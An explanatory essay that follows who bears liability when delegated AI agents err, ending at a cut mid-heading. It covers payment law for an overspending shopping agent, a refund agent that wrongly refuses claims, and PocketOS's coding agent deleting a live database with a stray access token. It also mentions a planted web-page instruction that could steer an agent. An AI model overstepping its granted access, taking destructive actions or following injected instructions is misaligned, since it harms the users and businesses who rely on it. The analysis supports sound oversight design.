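Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Senior employees then saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but it didn't display the limits and couldn't stop the orders. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to an automatic stop.

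If the positions built up evenly, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so Knight would have passed the $2 million limit within a second. A $2 million position that lost the same proportion of its value would have cost about $140,000. The actual loss would have been somewhat higher, because orders already sent would still have gone through, but still far below $460 million.

This is strong evidence for automatic limits and against relying on people to watch a fast system. It also shows that a legal duty to have limits isn't enough, because the market access rule already applied to Knight. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) that the loss nearly bankrupted the firm. The fine was less than 3 per cent of the loss, so it probably gave brokers little extra reason to be careful.

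### Second signatures and careful trustees

No second technician checked Knight's installation, and no written procedure required a check. Many firms have one employee enter a large payment and another release it. If each employee independently catches 60 per cent of errors, together they catch 84 per cent. The gain is smaller if the second person trusts the first, or if both tend to miss the same errors.

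Another SEC rule requires dealers in privately negotiated derivatives to have procedures that authorise specified employees for particular types of transaction and set any numerical limits on that authority. People independent of the traders, or senior to them, must manage the risk. A retailer lacks that separation if the manager who saves on the clerk's wages also sets the agent's limit.

Trustees, who manage property for somebody else's benefit, have a broader duty. Most American states have adopted a model law called the Uniform Prudent Investor Act. It requires a trustee who delegates investment decisions to take reasonable care in choosing an adviser, setting terms that suit the trust, and periodically reviewing the adviser's work. A trustee who does all this generally isn't liable for the adviser's decisions.

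A retailer could follow the same steps by comparing several agents, setting limits that suit its own product returns and continuing to check the results. The release from liability is harder to copy, because the trust can still sue an adviser, who owes it a duty of care, but a customer can't sue a refund agent.

### The $900 coat

Suppose a shopper gives an agent her debit card details and tells it to buy a winter coat for up to $300. The agent misreads the instruction and buys one for $900. She considers the charge unauthorised, but the bank and the shop may consider the purchase valid. Mondaq's *When AI Clicks Pay* predicts that such conflicts will become more common.

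In the United States, Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic payments from consumers' accounts. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines an unauthorised transfer as one started by someone other than the consumer, without actual authority, that brings the consumer no benefit. The definition normally excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the card or code. Under the official commentary, if that person, such as a relative or co-worker, exceeds the authority given, the consumer is "fully liable" until she tells the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorised.

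If the agent counts as such a person, the shopper must pay the whole $900, although she agreed to only $300. Telling the bank afterwards would protect her only against the agent's later purchases.

It is unclear whether an agent counts as a "person", because the regulation defines the term as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. That seems to help the shopper, since she didn't give her card to a person. But a transfer counts as unauthorised only if a person other than the consumer started it. Her case is difficult because the bank can argue that she bought the coat herself if the agent is only a tool, or that she gave the vendor access if the vendor is the person who started the transfer.

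The "no benefit" condition is also a problem for her, because she received a coat. She would have a better argument if a fraudster had planted the instruction to overspend in a web page. Under the commentary, a transfer is unauthorised when somebody obtained the card through fraud, but this fraudster would have steered the agent without obtaining the card.

The banking industry is unsure who is liable for an agent's mistakes. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) concludes that consumers may be, but says it is uncertain how Regulation E applies. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warns banks that agents could dramatically increase the banks' own liability under the same regulation.

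If a court did find the purchase unauthorised, the shopper would lose much less. If she gave the bank adequate notice, she would usually lose at most $500 on a debit card or $50 on a credit card, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025). Card networks voluntarily promise cardholders no liability for unauthorised payments, but she would first have to show that this one was unauthorised.

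With a credit card, she could also dispute a charge for goods that she didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed. The payment itself might still count as authorised, because the credit card rules only require whoever made it to have actual, implied or *apparent* authority. Apparent authority means that the cardholder made it look as if whoever paid had permission. According to Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, that arguably covers an agent that overspends.

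#### The same purchase in Britain

Under Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment counts as authorised only if the payer consented to it. If the payer denies consenting, the payment firm has to show that they did, and a record that somebody used the card isn't necessarily enough. The payer normally bears at most £35 of an unauthorised payment, unless they were fraudulent or grossly negligent. EU law is similar, with a €50 cap.

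The shopper therefore starts from a stronger position in Britain, but the law doesn't settle whether her general permission to the agent counts as consent to a purchase three times over her limit. She may not need to find out, because British consumers can cancel most online orders within 14 days of delivery and get their money back. This right doesn't cover concert tickets or hotel rooms.

Britain also makes payment firms reimburse many people tricked by fraudsters into sending a bank transfer. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally, up to £85,000. Freshfields (2026), a law firm, considers what would happen if a similar rule covered agents, and warns that the total cost could be significant because agents can authorise payments so quickly. Under such a rule, each firm would pay £300 of a £600 overspend. The vendor whose agent misread the instruction would pay nothing unless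 the firms' contracts made it share the loss. Freshfields suggests that the firms consider such terms.

| How she paid | Who probably bears the overspend | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| American debit card | The shopper | Whether software, or its vendor, is a "person" she gave access to |
| American credit card | The shopper, unless she can reject the coat | Whether her $300 instruction limits the agent's apparent authority |
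| British debit card | Nobody, if she cancels in time | Whether general permission counts as consent to this payment |

The agent may choose the payment method itself. The Consumer Bankers Association expects some agents to look for cheaper alternatives to the card networks, such as stablecoins (digital tokens tied to a currency), which may offer fewer protections. To save the shopper a small fee, an agent could choose a method that doesn't give her the right to a refund. A careful user would limit how the agent pays as well as how much it spends.

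#### Banks write their own terms

In November 2026 Wells Fargo told customers that they are responsible for what their AI agents do with their money, PYMNTS reported in *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). Two weeks later, regulators were examining whether banks' liability policies on agents are unfair, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026).

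Terms like these can't settle the $900 case. The CFPB's commentary bars any agreement that makes a consumer liable for more of an unauthorised transfer than Regulation E allows, and a consumer's carelessness can't raise that limit. The bank's terms therefore can't remove the cap if the coat was an unauthorised purchase, and if it was authorised, the shopper would probably have borne the cost without them.

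Banks can also keep agents out altogether. Major American banks have been detecting and deleting unauthorised third-party agents that act in customers' accounts, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Crack Down on Unauthorized AI Agents Operating Inside Customer Accounts* (2026). A user may have granted the agent autonomy, and the vendor may have built it to pay bills on its own, but the bank decides whether it can operate on the bank's system. Blocking agents can protect customers, though it could also protect a bank from agents that would move customers' savings to a competitor.

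### Limits that the shopper signs

These disputes can be hard to resolve because a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. Panellists discussed this problem at a banking conference in November, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). An enforcement attorney from New York argued there that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

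Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, tries to supply the missing record. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* describes the protocol's two *mandates*, or digitally signed statements. An Intent Mandate records what the consumer wants, and a Cart Mandate records a particular purchase. The signatures tie the purchase to the consumer's stated limits and make later changes to either mandate detectable.

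In the example, the shopper would sign an intent to buy one winter coat for at most $300. When the agent presented a $900 cart, the shop or payment company could compare it with the intent and refuse the payment. If one of them let the payment through anyway, the signed intent would give the shopper much better evidence in a dispute with the bank than her word alone.

Somebody still has to make the comparison, and a payment company outside the protocol has no duty to check because the protocol is a private scheme. The limit also has to cover everything the agent might do with the money. If the shopper signed for "up to $300" without specifying one coat, the agent could buy three at $300 each. No signature would prevent the agent from spending $290 on a coat in the wrong size.

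OpenAI's wallet avoids much of the problem by having the user approve each purchase. A signed mandate is more useful when the user won't be there to approve the purchase, for example when an agent waits overnight for a price to fall.

### What financial regulators did in 2026

The FCA joined the other British regulators in their statement on personal agents and also plans its own framework. PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) lists the framework's subjects as agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution.

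In November the FCA also told financial firms to prepare for customers who send an agent in their place. As Albu reports, a firm should work out how to recognise an agent, what its customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. The FCA asked firms to consider whether to accept payment instructions from agents at all, and what liabilities they would take on if they did. It plans a "policy sprint" with firms and technology providers on these questions.

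The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and other derivatives, is at an earlier stage. It scheduled a public forum for 28 October, with a session on whether and how its rules should apply when autonomous agents trade for market participants. The agenda included no proposed rule, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026).

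FINRA's annual oversight report for 2026 warns brokers that agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority their users intended. It suggests that firms consider where to keep a person involved and how to track an agent's actions and restrict what it can do. The report adds no new requirements, but FINRA's existing rules on supervision apply to firms that use agents.

So far, regulators have mostly asked firms to apply existing rules to new software. Chargeflow (2026), a company that handles payment disputes for merchants, found that in November no law in force in the US, the EU or Britain had been written for purchases by agents.

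### Actions without a price

Limits on financial delegates can be so precise partly because money comes in units. A broker can add up thousands of different trades and compare the total with a limit, but there is no such total for an agent that answers complaints or edits records.

A firm could instead limit the number of actions, for example by letting an agent delete no more than 100 records a day. But some deletions do far more harm than others. PocketOS's coding agent destroyed a live database by deleting a single storage volume, so even a limit of one deletion a day would have allowed it. A firm needs to block actions like this or require a backup that the agent can't reach.

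Even a spending limit may measure the wrong thing, since an agent that wrongly refuses a refund stays within it. *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a research paper from Dubai's financial regulator, the DFSA, distinguishes between controlling the actions an agent may take and controlling the outcomes its owner intended. Spending limits control only the actions.

The market access rule also works because orders have to pass through a broker to reach an exchange. A refund agent restricted to one payment system has a similar checkpoint. A personal agent with a web browser can reach thousands of sites, and no single company sees everything it does. The vendor is the most likely gatekeeper, but it gains when customers use the agent more. A broker also earns more from extra trades, but it can lose its own capital if a customer's program trades out of control.

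Human delegates also have something to lose. A broker who exceeds the authority a customer gave them may face a lawsuit or lose the right to work in the industry. An AI agent has no career or savings to protect. A regulator could ban a model, but the vendor might release a similar one the next month, and the ban would also remove the agent from businesses where it had worked well.

Finance partly avoids this problem by licensing the people behind the program. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* page refers to a requirement that people who design, develop or significantly modify trading algorithms register with FINRA. This requirement would be hard to copy for AI agents, because thousands of people may have contributed to a general-purpose model, and few of them will have considered how it should handle refunds. The person who connects the agent to the shop's money and sets its limit is easier to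 identify. In a small shop, though, that person may be an owner with no training in software or risk.

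## Who is liable when a promoted agent errs?

Suppose the retailer's refund agent has handled claims of up to $200 on its own for several months. The retailer meant only to let it pay these claims, but the same setting also lets it refuse them. The vendor then switches the agent to a new model without telling the retailer. The old model applied the 30-day return period only to customers who had changed their minds. The new one also applies it to faulty goods, so it refuses a valid claim for a kettle that stopped working after six weeks.

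In four weeks the agent refuses 1,000 claims, 300 of them wrongly. Those 300 claims average $80 each, so the shop has wrongly withheld $24,000. The supervisor checks only refunds that the agent has paid, so the shop learns of the problem when complaints accumulate.

These customers can claim almost the same from the shop whether or not the agent was promoted, but the promotion can greatly change what the shop recovers from the vendor.

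### What the shop owes its customers

The simplest claim is for the refund itself. The shop owes that money under its returns policy and, in Britain, under consumer law. The debt doesn't depend on whether anybody was careless, so the customer only has to show the purchase, the fault and the dates. The same would be true if a clerk had refused the claim. The shop can't postpone payment while it argues with the vendor.

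A shop that waits for complaints may gain from the mistake. If 60 of the 300 customers persist, it pays $4,800 and keeps the $19,200 it owes the other 240. The shop has the records to find those customers, and a regulator could fine it for not paying them.

Some customers lose more than the refund. One might believe the refusal, throw the kettle away and pay to repair the worktop it scorched, without learning that the shop should have helped. Claims for such losses depend on whether the shop is responsible for what its software told people.

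### Can the shop blame the software?

Air Canada tried to avoid liability for its chatbot's error. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It suggested that he could apply for the discount retroactively, which the airline's rules didn't allow. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded him C$650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

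The airline had suggested, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", according to the law firm Lerners. The legal academic Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, described the case as a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. It is therefore better evidence of how judges are likely to react than of settled law.

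The usual rules for delegates fit software awkwardly. An employer is generally liable for the wrongs its employees commit at work, and a business is bound by deals its representatives make with its authority. Both rules require a person who can commit a wrong or agree to act for somebody else, and a program can do neither.

Courts can hold a company liable for its program's errors by treating the output as the company's own. On 9 June 2026 a regional court in Munich did this with Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, which had falsely linked two publishers to scams. Heaton (2026) reports in *You can't blame the AI* that the court called the summaries "the defendant's own statements" and rejected Google's argument that users could check the sources themselves. Google planned to appeal, according to the Irish Sun's *German court holds Google responsible for AI search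 errors*.

On that reasoning, the shop itself made all 300 refusals, whether or not a clerk clicked a button first. The permission log would weaken the shop's position, since it records that the shop let the agent refuse claims. The same reasoning would apply if the agent had exceeded its limits and refused a $350 claim reserved for the clerk, because the customer had no way of knowing about the limit.

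Vendors can also face claims directly. Competition Policy International's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes a case against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants. An American court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that the tool acted as an agent of the employers who used it. The ruling didn't decide whether Workday was liable, and claims over a refund agent would involve different law. Still, a vendor can't assume that its customers will be the only defendants.

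A user's permission doesn't always protect the vendor either. In March 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked Perplexity's shopping agent from logging into people's Amazon accounts. The users had agreed to it, but Amazon hadn't. The case had reached an appeals court by June.

### California's ban on one defence

Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* (AB 316) has barred arguments like Air Canada's. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not plead that it caused the harm autonomously, and this applies to both the shop and the vendor.

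Under the section, a defendant may still present evidence about causation, whether anyone could have foreseen the harm, and other people's share of the fault. If a customer sued over the scorched worktop, neither the shop nor the vendor could argue in its defence that the agent had acted on its own. But the shop could argue that the vendor had changed the model without warning, and the vendor could reply that the shop had let the agent refuse claims without anyone checking.

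The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". It doesn't create a new claim, so a plaintiff must still prove liability on another ground, such as California's general duty of ordinary care. The ban may change little in practice if most judges would have rejected the defence anyway, as the Canadian tribunal did.

Srinivasan (2026) points out a bigger limitation, which is that AB 316 assumes a chain in which one company develops a system, another deploys it and a user directs it. If the refund agent had acted on a false report from a courier's agent, the shop might not be able to tell which company's software made the mistake. Srinivasan therefore wants lawmakers to act before courts have to improvise, by requiring systems that make an agent's actions traceable.

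### Was the promotion careless?

A person or company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and so causes harm that it could have foreseen. The 300 customers rarely need to sue the shop for negligence, because the debt is easier to prove. Courts in many common-law countries are also reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses, although they make exceptions, such as when someone relies on inaccurate advice, as Moffatt did. Negligence matters more when a customer suffers physical damage, or when the shop and the vendor argue about who caused the losses.

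Here the promotion does change the result, because a court could examine the decision to promote the agent, starting with the evidence for it. The clerk had checked 600 drafts without finding an error, but suppose 590 of them proposed a payment and only ten a refusal. Ten correct refusals in a row are compatible with an error rate as high as 26 per cent. The record would then justify letting the agent pay claims but provide almost no evidence for letting it refuse them.

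The shop would find it harder to defend the lack of checks afterwards. In the first week after the update, the agent refused about 250 claims, 75 of them wrongly. A supervisor who checked 20 random refusals and recognised only 60 per cent of the wrong ones would still have had about a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one. The shop could then have stopped the agent and prevented the other 225 wrong refusals, worth $18,000.

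American judges sometimes compare the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Leaving out the precaution is careless if

*B* < *P* × *L*

At $1 each, 20 checks a week cost $80 over four weeks. If there were a 5 per cent chance of an update like this in any four-week period, the checks would prevent an expected loss of $900 (5 per cent of $18,000). They are worth making, although most of the benefit goes to the customers.

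Sending all 1,000 refusals to the clerk would cost $1,000, or $920 more than the sample, and would prevent only another $300 of expected loss even if the clerk caught every mistake. A court that accepted these figures could find that the shop was entitled to promote the agent but careless not to check a sample of its refusals. The result would be different for an agent that refused medical treatment, where *L* is much larger.

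To defend itself, the shop would need dated records of who approved the promotion, which drafts they relied on, what the setting allowed and what anyone checked later. Such records can also hurt the shop, since an email in which the clerk asked who would look at the refusals would be strong evidence for the other side.

The vendor also has to explain whether it tested the new model on refusals and why it sent no notice. If it had sent one and the shop had ignored it, the shop would bear more of the blame.

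### The EU's new product liability rules

Under product liability law, a victim can claim for harm from a defective product without proving that the maker was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends this to software. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) made the first of these dates a day earlier.

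The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) won't help the 300 customers, because the recitals in the adopted text exclude purely financial loss. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss of data that isn't used for work. The shop can't claim either, because only natural persons can.

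The rules would matter more for a personal agent that deleted its owner's family photographs while tidying a laptop. If the owner could not get them back for free, the vendor might have to pay for their recovery. The owner would have to show that the agent was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the loss.

Several provisions make this easier to prove. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the vendor doesn't comply. The court must also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. The vendor can rebut these presumptions, but it can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the victim.

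Under the directive, a manufacturer normally isn't liable for a defect that arose after the product went on sale. It loses that defence if the defect came from its own software update or from the lack of an update needed for safety. The developer of a defective model inside the agent can also be liable.

How a promotion affects these claims depends on who made it. If a company loosened the agent's permissions and somebody else got hurt, the company's mistake wouldn't reduce what the vendor owed the victim. But if the laptop's owner had carelessly switched off every approval prompt, a court could reduce the owner's compensation.

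A deployer can become the manufacturer by making a *substantial modification*. Unless product safety law sets a different threshold, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee, and must create or increase a hazard. Using a permission setting the vendor provided would probably not qualify, since the vendor should have foreseen it, but removing the vendor's ceiling on permissions might.

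A company also counts as a manufacturer if it sells somebody else's agent under its own name, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) warns businesses. A retailer that puts its logo on another company's shopping assistant could therefore owe compensation for defects in software it has never examined.

### What can the shop recover from the vendor?

The shop probably can't recover the $24,000, because it owed that money to its customers before the agent made any mistake. Its losses are the extra costs the mistake caused. Suppose it spends $3,000 rechecking the 1,000 refusals and another $3,000 on $10 vouchers for the people it wrongly turned away. It may also lose some customers for good.

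Whether the vendor must pay depends first on what it promised. The contract might guarantee a certain accuracy or notice of model changes, or it might offer the software "as is". It might also exclude lost profits and cap other damages at a year's fees. If the shop pays $300 a month, that cap is $3,600. Even if the shop proved a breach, it would recover nothing for lost future sales and would bear at least $2,400 of its $6,000 loss.

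English law gives the shop some protection, because a business that uses its own standard terms generally can't limit its liability for a breach unless the limit is reasonable. But a small shop would have to go to court over a few thousand dollars to use that protection. Interface notes that deployers often carry an unfair share of the legal burden because they have less bargaining power.

By promoting the agent, the shop could lose its claim to even the capped amount. If the vendor's instructions required a person to review every refusal, the vendor would argue that the shop caused the losses by using the product outside its terms. The shop would need a copy of the instructions as they stood on the day of the promotion, since the vendor could later revise them online. It would also need a dated list of model versions, and the vendor may be the only one who has it.

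The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, quoted by Competition Policy International, warns that contracts between vendors and businesses "do not bind consumers or regulators". A shop with a bad contract still has to pay all 300 refunds.

### Will insurance pay?

Ordinary business insurance may not cover an agent's mistakes. A general liability policy mainly covers injury and property damage, so it would probably not pay for late refunds even if it didn't mention AI. Some policies now do mention it. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions that insurers could add to these policies from January 2026. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) says that insurers, courts and regulators are leaving businesses to pay for their chatbots' invented answers.

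Specialist insurance also exists. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that covers losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Under such a policy, the shop's 600 drafts would be useful evidence of how well the agent worked before the update.

Promoting the agent could put the shop's insurance cover at risk. If the insurer set its price assuming that a clerk approved every decision, it might refuse to pay after the shop removed that approval step without telling the insurer. The shop should ask its insurer before changing the setting, and keep a record of the answer.

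### Who could have saved PocketOS's database?

The refund case has two companies to blame, while four were involved in the accident at PocketOS, which makes car rental software. PocketOS's coding agent used a stray access token to delete the company's live database. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the accident to 24 April 2026. The company's founder published his account the next day, and Railway, the cloud host, later published its own.

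The agent was Cursor, a coding product, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when a credential didn't match. PocketOS had created the stray token only to add and remove web domains, but the token gave access to the company's whole Railway account. The agent apparently expected the deletion to affect only the test environment.

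Crane wrote that the newest backup he could use was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers were arriving to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, so Crane spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway eventually recovered all the data, according to Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

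| Company | Its role | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Deployer | Kept the token where the agent couldn't read it, and a separate backup elsewhere |
| Cursor | Agent vendor | Made the agent stop for approval before it sent a deletion command |
| Anthropic | Model vendor | Trained the model to ask for help when a credential failed, not to look for another |
| Railway | Cloud host | Delayed the deletion, and made narrow tokens the obvious choice |

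Railway had the most reliable remedy. Its dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions made through its API took effect immediately. Within days of the accident, Railway extended the same delay to the API. The delay protects customers from mistaken deletions by any agent or employee, and nobody has to predict what a model will do.

Railway might also have foreseen the problem. Its support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) concerns another customer, whose volume disappeared on 13 April. An employee explained that such deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the documentation warned of this. If Railway knew of that case before 24 April, a court could ask why it hadn't already added the delay. But the warning weakens PocketOS's position too, because its developers could have read it.

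The two companies disagree about the token. Crane says that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted and that nothing warned him how powerful this one was. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens that Railway offered, including some limited to a single project, but concedes that the sign-up steps didn't make the right choice obvious. Screenshots of those steps from when PocketOS created the token would help settle this.

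Cursor's responsibility depends partly on whether the agent had to ask for approval before running commands, which Crane doesn't say. He quotes Cursor's advertised protections against destructive commands and says that PocketOS had added its own safety rules. Cursor would have a much better defence if PocketOS had switched off the approval prompts, but PocketOS would have a strong claim that the product was defective if the prompts were on and failed.

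The agent also wrote what Crane calls a confession, listing the rules it had broken. The command itself and the token's permissions are more reliable evidence, because a model's later explanation of an action may not match what caused it.

The case against Anthropic is the hardest to make. Its model's fix for the problem was terrible, but Anthropic didn't connect the model to the database and couldn't see PocketOS's files. The auto mode in Anthropic's own coding product blocks searches for passwords the user never mentioned, but Cursor was in a better position than Anthropic to add a similar check to Cursor's product.

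PocketOS couldn't have used the new EU directive even if the accident had happened in Europe a year later, since it is a company and the data was for business use. It would have to rely on its contracts and on negligence law. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that many people online blamed Crane himself.

### Should vendors pay more as autonomy rises?

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, warned that people often blame the nearest human for an automated system's failure, even when that person had little control over it. She called that person a *moral crumple zone* because they absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

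Crane fits the description only partly, because he ran the company that stored the token and chose the backups. A clerk who must approve 400 refusals an hour fits it much better, because the shop could point to the clerk's approval whenever the agent made a mistake. Promoting the agent removes this excuse, so the managers must defend their own decision to promote it.

Interface proposes a general rule that matches liability to control. It sorts agents into five levels by how broad their tasks are, who decides when and how they act, and how freely they can reach outside systems. Users, who here include businesses like the shop, would carry most of the liability at the lower levels. At levels 4 and 5, much of it would move to the developers, as British law moves responsibility away from the person in a self-driving car. Victims could hold the companies that built the model and the product jointly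 responsible, so they wouldn't have to work out which had made the error.

The rule would give vendors a reason to build better controls, since an agent that asked for approval before making large payments would cost them less in claims. Interface also suggests special insurance that would pay victims promptly and then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

But the shop can raise its agent's autonomy by changing a setting. Under a simple version of the rule, the shop would save the clerk's wages and the vendor would pay for the agent's mistakes. Interface recognises this danger and would keep users responsible for choosing an agent carefully and overseeing it. It also points out that British vehicles need official authorisation, while no authority has approved the agents that businesses buy.

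The levels would cause disputes. In Interface's summary, responsibility starts to move towards developers at level 3, but in the main text users remain responsible up to that level. A refund agent that handles small claims alone and escalates large ones could plausibly be at level 3 or 4, so liability would depend largely on a label that no test can yet assign reliably.

An article in Lawfare places more responsibility on the person who chose to rely on the machine. It accepts that developers are usually best placed to find and fix defects in such complex systems, but argues that it makes little sense to hold only the developer accountable if a doctor uses an AI tool knowing its error rate. By the same argument, a shop that accepts a known error rate to save on wages should pay for the errors.

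That argument is convincing for the risks the shop knew about, but the shop could not accept the risk of a model change that nobody told it about. A fair division of liability would depend on what each company could have prevented. The vendor would be liable for the 75 wrong refusals in the first week, before even a careful shop would have noticed. The two companies would share the costs of the other 225, because the vendor changed the model and the shop checked nothing. Dividing liability this way requires a record of when the model changed and what each company did about it, but it does not require an autonomy level.

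Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, also argues that existing law on civil wrongs largely fits AI. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, he favours targeted changes and thinks that only complex systems and systems that benefit third parties raise distinctive problems. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps, especially in the liability of model developers.

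European politicians are divided on the same point. The Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new law that would make AI companies liable for harm as other manufacturers are (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But the AI Act doesn't give victims a right to compensation, and the new product rules don't cover lost money. For now, a European customer who is wrongly refused a refund has to claim it from the shop.

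## How could the decision be divided among the three?

Society can control a risky activity by making people pay for the harm they cause (*liability*) or by setting rules before anyone gets hurt (*regulation*). Letting a firm decide how much its agent does alone relies mainly on liability, whereas a law that requires a person to approve each payment is regulation. The law professor Steven Shavell, in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), compared the two methods by asking four questions:

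- Who knows more about the risk, the private parties or the authorities?
- Could whoever causes the harm pay for it?
- Would the victims sue?
- How much does each method cost to run?

Liability works well when firms understand the risk, can pay for the harm and expect victims to sue. The case for regulation grows as those conditions fail.

### The four tests applied to agents

Agents complicate the first test because two firms each know part of the risk. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an article on the EU's AI Act, the companies behind general-purpose models usually have more technical expertise, while those that build or use the finished systems understand the setting better. A regulator knows less than either firm about one shop's refunds, but it may know more about dangers that are similar everywhere and take specialist evidence to assess, such as a drug's side effects.

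A retailer can easily repay $80, but a vendor's mistake can affect all its customers at once. If a bad update cost each of 1,000 shops $6,000, the vendor would owe $6 million, which could bankrupt a small company. Liability gives a firm little reason to guard against losses greater than its assets.

Many victims never sue. In the earlier example, only 60 of the 300 customers whom the agent wrongly refused persisted with their claims. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that any party that could reduce harm but doesn't pay for it will invest too little in prevention. If only the shop paid, for example, the vendor would have less reason to test its updates.

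In *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, Shavell shows that negligence law is cheaper to enforce than regulation because it costs little until somebody gets hurt, while regulators also have to check firms that never cause any harm. A duty to approve every refund would cost the retailer $10,000 a month even if its agent made no mistakes, and the regulator that imposed the duty wouldn't pay any of it.

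### Why the shop promotes its agent too early

A firm that pays for only part of the harm will take too little care, even if it calculates its own costs correctly. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, writes *x* for what a firm spends on care, *p*(*x*) for the probability of an accident and *h* for the harm. The best level of care for society minimises

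*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*

but a firm that faces only liability minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

where *q* is the chance that the victim sues and *y* is what the firm owns.

Suppose a wrong refund still costs the shop $80, but now also costs customers $120 on average, because some refunds go to fraudsters who have broken into a customer's account and also spend the store credit there. The total loss is $200, so a $1 review is worthwhile for the shop and its customers together if the error rate is above 0.5 per cent. For the shop alone, the rate must be above 1.25 per cent. The shop would therefore promote the agent after about 240 drafts without an error, when it should wait for about 600.

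An agent with a true error rate of 1 per cent has about a 9 per cent chance of completing 240 drafts without an error, but only about a 1 in 400 chance of completing 600. If the shop promotes this agent, it saves $10,000 a month on reviews and loses $8,000 to mistakes, a net gain of $2,000, while its customers lose $12,000.

The threat of claims narrows the gap. If a fifth of the customers recovered their losses, the shop would expect to pay another $24 per mistake, and its break-even rate would fall to about 0.96 per cent. It would then keep the clerk for this agent, but it would still promote an agent with an error rate of 0.7 per cent, which is also too high.

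*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the same result for agents in general and gives a second reason why firms check too little. A firm that checks its agent carefully produces tools and safety knowledge that other firms benefit from without paying. Even a shop that compensated every customer might therefore check less than would be best for everyone.

### The case for firms and the case for rules

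Anthropic's warning against a legal duty to approve every action supports leaving most of these decisions to firms. Shavell's first and fourth tests do too, for much ordinary business. No legislature can know that a certain reply closes a case in one office's ticketing software, and courts spend nothing on a firm whose agent does no harm.

The White House adviser David Sacks has defended consumers' freedom to use agents. After banks complained about personal agents in customers' accounts, he replied that the customers had shared their data willingly (Vogel, 2026, *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*). If a customer wants an agent to move her money and accepts the risk, it is hard to see why a bank should overrule her.

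The American senators Hawley and Murphy have proposed extending federal anti-hacking law to developers and operators whose agents recklessly cause damage. The best argument for a binding rule like this is that many victims had no part in the decision. A person whose records an agent deletes may never have agreed to the vendor's terms or seen the deployer's settings. Because the proposal covers both vendors and deployers, it would also give each a reason to take care.

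But recklessness is a hard standard to meet. A shop that promoted its agent after 240 perfect drafts would have calculated carefully but left out its customers' losses, so the senators' rule probably wouldn't cover it. The argument for letting firms decide is much weaker when the person who accepts the risk isn't the one who suffers the harm.

### A divided arrangement

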